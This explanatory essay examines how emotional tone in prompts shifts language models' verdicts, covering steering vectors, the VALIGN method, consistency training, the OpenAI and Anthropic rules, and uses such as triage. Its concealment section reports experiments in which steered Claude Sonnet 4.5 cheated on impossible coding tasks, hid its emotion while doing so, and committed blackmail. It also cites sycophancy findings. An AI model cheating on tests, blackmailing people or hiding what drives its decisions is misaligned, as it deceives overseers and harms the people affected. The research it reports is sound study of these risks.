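Sauter and Schirmer computed the vector from 106 dilemmas and tested it on 32 others. Adding it made the model respond more strongly to the suffering, while subtracting it reduced the shift to zero and then reversed it. At the strongest setting, the model was less willing to break the rule when the dilemma described suffering than when it was worded plainly. A developer would therefore have to choose the strength carefully to avoid creating the opposite bias.

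Sauter and Schirmer also tried instructions to play down the emotional details. At its strongest setting, steering shifted the verdicts further in the same direction than the instructions did. Its main advantage is that a developer can adjust its strength gradually, whereas it's hard to find a wording that reduces the effect by the right amount. But steering also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and moral judgment by 1 to 3 percentage points.

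This reduction comes from steering only the emotional versions of the prompts. To do the same, a deployed model would first have to recognise which prompts are emotional. Subtracting the vector for every prompt would also change the calm verdicts, and could leave the gap between the calm and emotional verdicts intact. If the emotional version measures 3 along the vector and the calm one measures 1, subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1, which are still 2 apart.

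Projection avoids this by removing whatever lies along a chosen direction, so both versions end up at zero. Hwang and colleagues use it in VALIGN, a method that reduces sensitivity to framing by tying a model's decisions to its stated values. It doesn't retrain the model. It has three parts:

- A system prompt tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and "emotional pull" of a case and rely on its core values.
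- The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions, record its activity about two thirds of the way through its layers, and turn this into a vector $w$. They add the vector when the model reads a new case.
- They find the four directions, $v_1$ to $v_4$, along which changes in time frame and vividness alter the activity most, and project them out.

If $h$ is the original activity and $\alpha$ the strength of the value vector, the result is

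$$h' = h^* - \sum_{k=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot v_k)\,v_k, \qquad h^* = h + \alpha w.$$

The table gives flip rates in percent before and after VALIGN. The last row gives the range for plain paraphrases without VALIGN.

| Retelling | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 39.9 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 31.5 | 47.2 → 32.5 |
| Different time frame | 30.2 → 13.3 | 23.0 → 16.8 | 37.9 → 19.5 |
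| More vivid | 17.4 → 13.4 | 8.6 → 6.4 | 14.0 → 11.3 |
| Plain paraphrase | 18.0 to 23.3 | 11.3 to 21.4 | 14.0 to 21.5 |

Vividness is the closest of these to emotional tone, and even before the treatment it flipped no more decisions than plain paraphrasing did. The large improvements were in values and time frames, where some of the retellings arguably change the substance. For example, one version describes an online post as "unsafe for people", while another describes the same post as a contested idea.

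Much of the benefit may also come from the words in the system prompt. For Qwen, the general instruction about values lowered the overall flip rate from 32.3% to 22.0%, and the complete method lowered it only slightly further, to 21.1%. The internal changes made a larger difference for Llama, lowering the rate from 20.8% to 13.2%. Llama-3.1-70B's rate fell from 86.1% to 38.2%, which was still higher than any smaller model's rate without treatment.

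Companies usually can't apply either steering method to a commercial model. Both sets of experiments used single prompts, so the results may not carry over to long conversations. A vector built from descriptions of suffering also might not reduce the effect of a user's anger, because different emotions correspond to different directions inside the model.

### Keeping the verdicts that ought to change

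VALIGN's lower flip rates could also mean that the models had become less responsive to everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, VALIGN brought the flip rate for every kind of retelling below the rate for plain paraphrases before VALIGN, which suggests that it makes decisions steadier in general. Hwang and colleagues' retellings are meant to keep the facts fixed, so they don't test whether the model would still respond to a new fact.

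Gautam and colleagues found that training a model to stay calm when a user rejected its answers without giving reasons also made it more easily misled by bad arguments, by 14.4 percentage points on one test. They suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with other views instead of pushing back. Developers should also test the model with good arguments, because it still has to change its answer when the user is right.

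Consistency training can preserve a model's sensitivity to facts if the training cases include different facts. The shop could write a calm letter and an angry letter about a zip that broke by itself, and a second such pair in which the customer admits catching the zip in a car door. The training target for each angry letter is the verdict the model gave on the calm letter in the same pair. If the verdicts on the calm letters are right, the training rewards the model for approving the first refund and refusing the second, however angry the customer is.

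The same method fails when the emotion is evidence. If a developer paired the employee's complaint with a version that left out her fear, the training would teach the model that her fear has no bearing on what her laughter meant. Someone therefore has to check that the emotion is incidental in every training pair. Cases where the emotion is informative should instead go into a separate test of whether the model still changes its verdict in response to it.

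## Whether models should ignore tone

Before the shop trains its model to treat furious and calm letters alike, it has to decide that they deserve the same treatment. That seems obvious for a refund on a jacket, but less so for a patient's fear or a wrongdoer's remorse. Researchers and developers disagree about what a model should do with such feelings.

### The same verdict for the same facts

The simplest view is that a judge should reach the same verdict whenever the facts are the same. Two customers whose zips broke within a week have the same claim on the shop. If anger changes the decision, the outcome depends on temperament and writing skill, which is unfair to customers who dislike making a scene or are writing in a second language. Some customers will also fake anger once they learn that it gets refunds.

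According to Techyes, the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 require ChatGPT to give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question. Saim and Jiang apply a similar standard to moral ratings. They call the shifts they found a vulnerability and warn that people could use emotion to manipulate a model's judgment.

The view that models should ignore tone and consider only the facts is hard to apply because it leaves open which feelings count as facts. If an employee laughed because she was terrified, that is a fact about her feelings, and it matters to her complaint. Someone who holds this view can accept that and still insist that the model give her fear the same weight whether she reports it flatly or in tears, because the view rules out responding to intensity for its own sake.

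### Feelings as evidence

The opposing view is that a model judges worse if it ignores feelings, because feelings carry information about motive, knowledge and harm. According to Saim and Jiang, an earlier study of Reddit disputes by Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on to reach their verdicts. In Saim and Jiang's own study, human raters did not mark acts down for negative emotions. They suggest that the raters may have read fear or sadness as a sign of extenuating circumstances.

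Probability theory shows how much a feeling should count. Take the man who backed into his neighbour's fence, and let $A$ mean that it was an accident, $D$ that he did it on purpose, and $R$ that he expresses remorse. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(D \mid R)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid D)}.$$

Suppose a person who damaged something is equally likely to have done it by accident or deliberately, and that 80% of people who do such damage by accident express remorse, compared with 20% of those who do it deliberately. If this person expresses remorse, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 80%, so a judge who disregarded the remorse would be ignoring good evidence.

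The same formula shows when remorse stops being evidence. Anyone can type "I feel terrible". If people learn that a model rewards those words, deliberate offenders will use them as often as everyone else, the last fraction will become 1, and the probability will stay at 50%. Professed feelings are most useful as evidence when nobody gains by faking them, or when something costly backs them up, such as an offer to pay for the fence. They are less reliable when a model is deciding on refunds or loans than when it is helping a user understand a friend.

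### People as the standard

Some researchers compare models with people and treat the difference as a fault in the models. Saim and Jiang call this difference an "alignment gap". There is a good argument for this approach. Nobody can measure how bad it is to cut a teenager off from the internet, so people's considered reactions may be the best standard available. People are also the ones affected by the verdicts.

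But the standard is hard to apply. Saim and Jiang's four raters disagreed about whether negative emotions should raise or lower a rating, so a model could not have matched them all. People can also share a bias, as the studies of jurors suggest.

A model that agrees with people's verdicts more often may also match their responses to emotion less closely. Sauter and Schirmer measured both on their 20 surveyed dilemmas, sorting the plain verdicts into three groups (keep the rule, break it, or divided). GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the plain dilemmas, while OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older open model, agreed on 35%. But when the dilemmas became emotional, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini). A developer who wants a model to respond "as people do" would have to decide which kind of match matters more.

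A more defensible version would hold models to the way people judge when they know where their feelings come from. In Schwarz and Clore's telephone study, people rated their lives lower on rainy days, but not when the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. They seem not to have wanted the rain to affect their answers. A model should then disregard incidental emotion, even though people often fail to, and still use emotion that people would endorse using on reflection. This comes close to the view that feelings are evidence, with people's reflective judgment as the test of which feelings qualify.

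### A manner that follows the mood

Many people would accept a compromise in which the user's mood affects how a model replies but not the substance of what it says. Similarly, a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a frightened patient than to a colleague, but doesn't change the diagnosis.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes rules with a similar structure in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Each default has a level of authority. Tone and style are guidelines, which a model may adjust in response to hints in the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that change only when someone explicitly asks, because, OpenAI explains, they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user can request a one-sided case for quitting, knowing that it is one-sided, but an upset user who hasn't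 asked for one should get the model's honest view.

The compromise works only if a model can change its manner without changing its substance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm also made them less accurate, which casts some doubt on this. A reply's manner can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. For example, a reply can imply that the user is in the right by dwelling on how hurt they must feel and never mentioning what the other person in the quarrel may have wanted.

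### Whether to leave a job tonight

In a harder case, the "substance" of a message includes more than one question. A user writes that her manager mocked her work in front of the whole team again. She has been crying for two hours, has written a resignation letter, and asks whether to send it tonight. Her message raises two questions: whether the manager behaved badly, and what she should do now.

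Her distress should barely affect the answer to the first question. Mocking someone in front of colleagues is equally wrong whether she cries or shrugs it off, although the harm is greater if she cries. If her distress seems out of proportion to what she has described, something worse may have happened, and the model can ask. It shouldn't assume that she is overreacting or that the manager is a bully.

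For the second question, her distress matters a great deal, because it changes the risks. Let $q$ be the probability that resigning is a mistake she would recognise after a few days, $L$ the cost of that mistake, and $c$ the cost of waiting. If a few days really are enough for her to notice the mistake, waiting is better when

$$qL > c.$$

Suppose a mistaken resignation would cost her the equivalent of $10,000 and waiting until Monday would cost $1,000. If she were calm and had been planning this for months, $q$, the probability that resigning is a mistake, might be 5%. The expected cost of resigning tonight would then be $500, and she could reasonably send the letter. If she were exhausted and had decided an hour ago, $q$ might be 25%, even though the manager's conduct was the same. The expected cost would then be $2,500, and she should wait.

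Distress can also raise $c$. If she is afraid to be in the same room as the manager, avoiding another day at work might be worth $4,000 to her, which again favours leaving. But she might be able to avoid that day by calling in sick, which would leave the decision open. An adviser that considered only the question she asked would miss that option. If the message suggests that she might hurt herself, the adviser should address her safety before the letter.

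A good reply would therefore be gentler than one to a calm user and might give different advice, but it would judge the manager in the same way. A consistency test that counted every change of advice as an error would penalise this reply. The direction of the change also matters, because distress is usually a reason for more caution in a case like this one, but it made some models more willing to endorse a risky step in the experiments on premature plans.

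OpenAI's current Model Spec covers a similar case, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. In the resignation case, the model can point out that she could still send the letter on Monday, but she decides when to send it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy because waiting does almost no harm. The example doesn't settle how hard a model should press someone who has much to lose by either waiting or acting.

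### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A model that ignored a user's distress altogether would fall short of this value.

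The new version also covers earlier conversations and stored memories. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as using what the model knows about a user to adjust its replies, without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. A model needs this restraint when someone asks about a colleague's email after half an hour of discussing a divorce. Under the version published by OpenAI (2025), if it was unclear whether a user had changed the subject, the model was instead to assume, where plausible, that earlier context still applied. However, that rule was about which instructions remain in force, and OpenAI did not write it to address moods.

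OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance at the same time, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The deleted guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that love of humanity is not a matter of style. If kindness is only a way of phrasing things, users can switch it off without losing anything of substance, but it may also include noticing that someone is in no state to resign tonight, which would affect the advice itself.

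Anthropic relies less on rules and more on Claude's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people and to be tactful without being dishonest. This is again a compromise in which the manner can change but the substance should not.

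Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover the whole document, so they don't show how steady either model's judgments are when users are upset. In a study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These two subjects were exceptions among those it examined, but many people write about relationships while upset.

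Developers also train models to respond more to some feelings. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, that taught ChatGPT to recognise distress, respond with care and direct people towards real-world support. OpenAI reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Training a model to ignore all emotional language could undo some of this work.

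### Whether training could teach concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues raise a different worry, about the emotion a model itself expresses. If developers train a model never to sound desperate or afraid, it may learn to hide its internal representations of desperation and fear while they continue to influence what it does. The researchers regard this hiding as a form of deception that could spread to other behaviour, and would rather have models whose emotional reactions are visible.

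The evidence comes from steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more and filled its text with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added the "desperate" vector, the model could cheat without any sign of emotion in its reasoning. The experiments don't show that training can separate behaviour from expression, because the researchers adjusted the vectors by hand and did not train a model to suppress its expressions. They present concealment as a possibility.

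In the same study, reducing the "nervous" vector made the model more likely to commit blackmail, perhaps because it hesitated less. A developer who subtracted a model's representation of fear to steady its judgments could also remove some useful caution.

The best reply to the worry is that a model's verdict can be trained separately from its tone. The shop wants the same refund decision for both letters, but it doesn't need its model to sound calm. The usual form of consistency training affects both, because it makes every token of the saved calm reply more likely, including the tokens that set its tone. The shop could instead compute the loss only on the tokens that state the decision. The model could then still write that it is sorry about the courier, or that the letter is upsetting to read.

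This reduces the risk but does not remove it. Many models reason in writing before they decide. If the shop also trains on calm reasoning, the model may learn to leave the customer's anger out of its written reasoning while the anger still affects the decision. If the shop trains on the decision alone, the model might reach the required verdict in familiar cases but still be swayed by tone in new ones. To detect either problem, the shop would need to test the model on kinds of letters left out of training and, if it has access, examine the model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors during training and deployment as an early warning of misconduct. The same measurements could show whether training had changed more than the model's wording.

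Jhaveri and colleagues' results also provide some evidence against concealment. Their fine-tuning lowered both Gemma's frustration and its rule-breaking, which would be surprising if the training had only hidden the frustration. But results from one model can't settle the question, and a fall in two behaviours is indirect evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Graders, triage tools and personal advisers

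Sauter and Schirmer suggest that how sensitive a model should be to emotion depends on its use. A legal AI system may need to be less sensitive so that it applies rules strictly, while the makers of a personal assistant may want it to be more sensitive. It also matters which emotions a model responds to and which part of its answer they affect.

A model that grades work has the strongest reason to ignore tone, except where emotion is part of what it assesses, as in a personal essay. The person who writes the marking guide should state which qualities earn marks, because the model can't tell from the essay alone whether the assignment called for moving writing.

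For a triage tool, a patient's alarm can be a symptom or a sign of how severe the pain is, so removing it could be dangerous. An unnecessary appointment also does far less harm than a missed heart attack, so it may be right for fear to raise the urgency of an unclear case. But calmness should not lower the urgency of a clear one, because some patients describe crushing chest pain calmly. A developer could set a rule that certain symptoms always lead to urgent care and that the patient's tone can only raise the urgency.

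Models most need to respond to feelings when they give personal advice, which is also when flattery does the most damage. The user's mood should affect how the model speaks, which risks it raises, and whether it suggests waiting or getting help, but it should not affect how the model describes what other people did, because those people have no chance to reply.

The same general model often does all three jobs, sometimes in one conversation. A father who has spent an hour describing his separation may ask the model to check his daughter's algebra and then ask whether her headache needs a doctor. The model should mark the algebra as it would if a stranger had submitted it. His worry about the headache is useful if it comes from something he has noticed about her, and the model can ask him whether it does.
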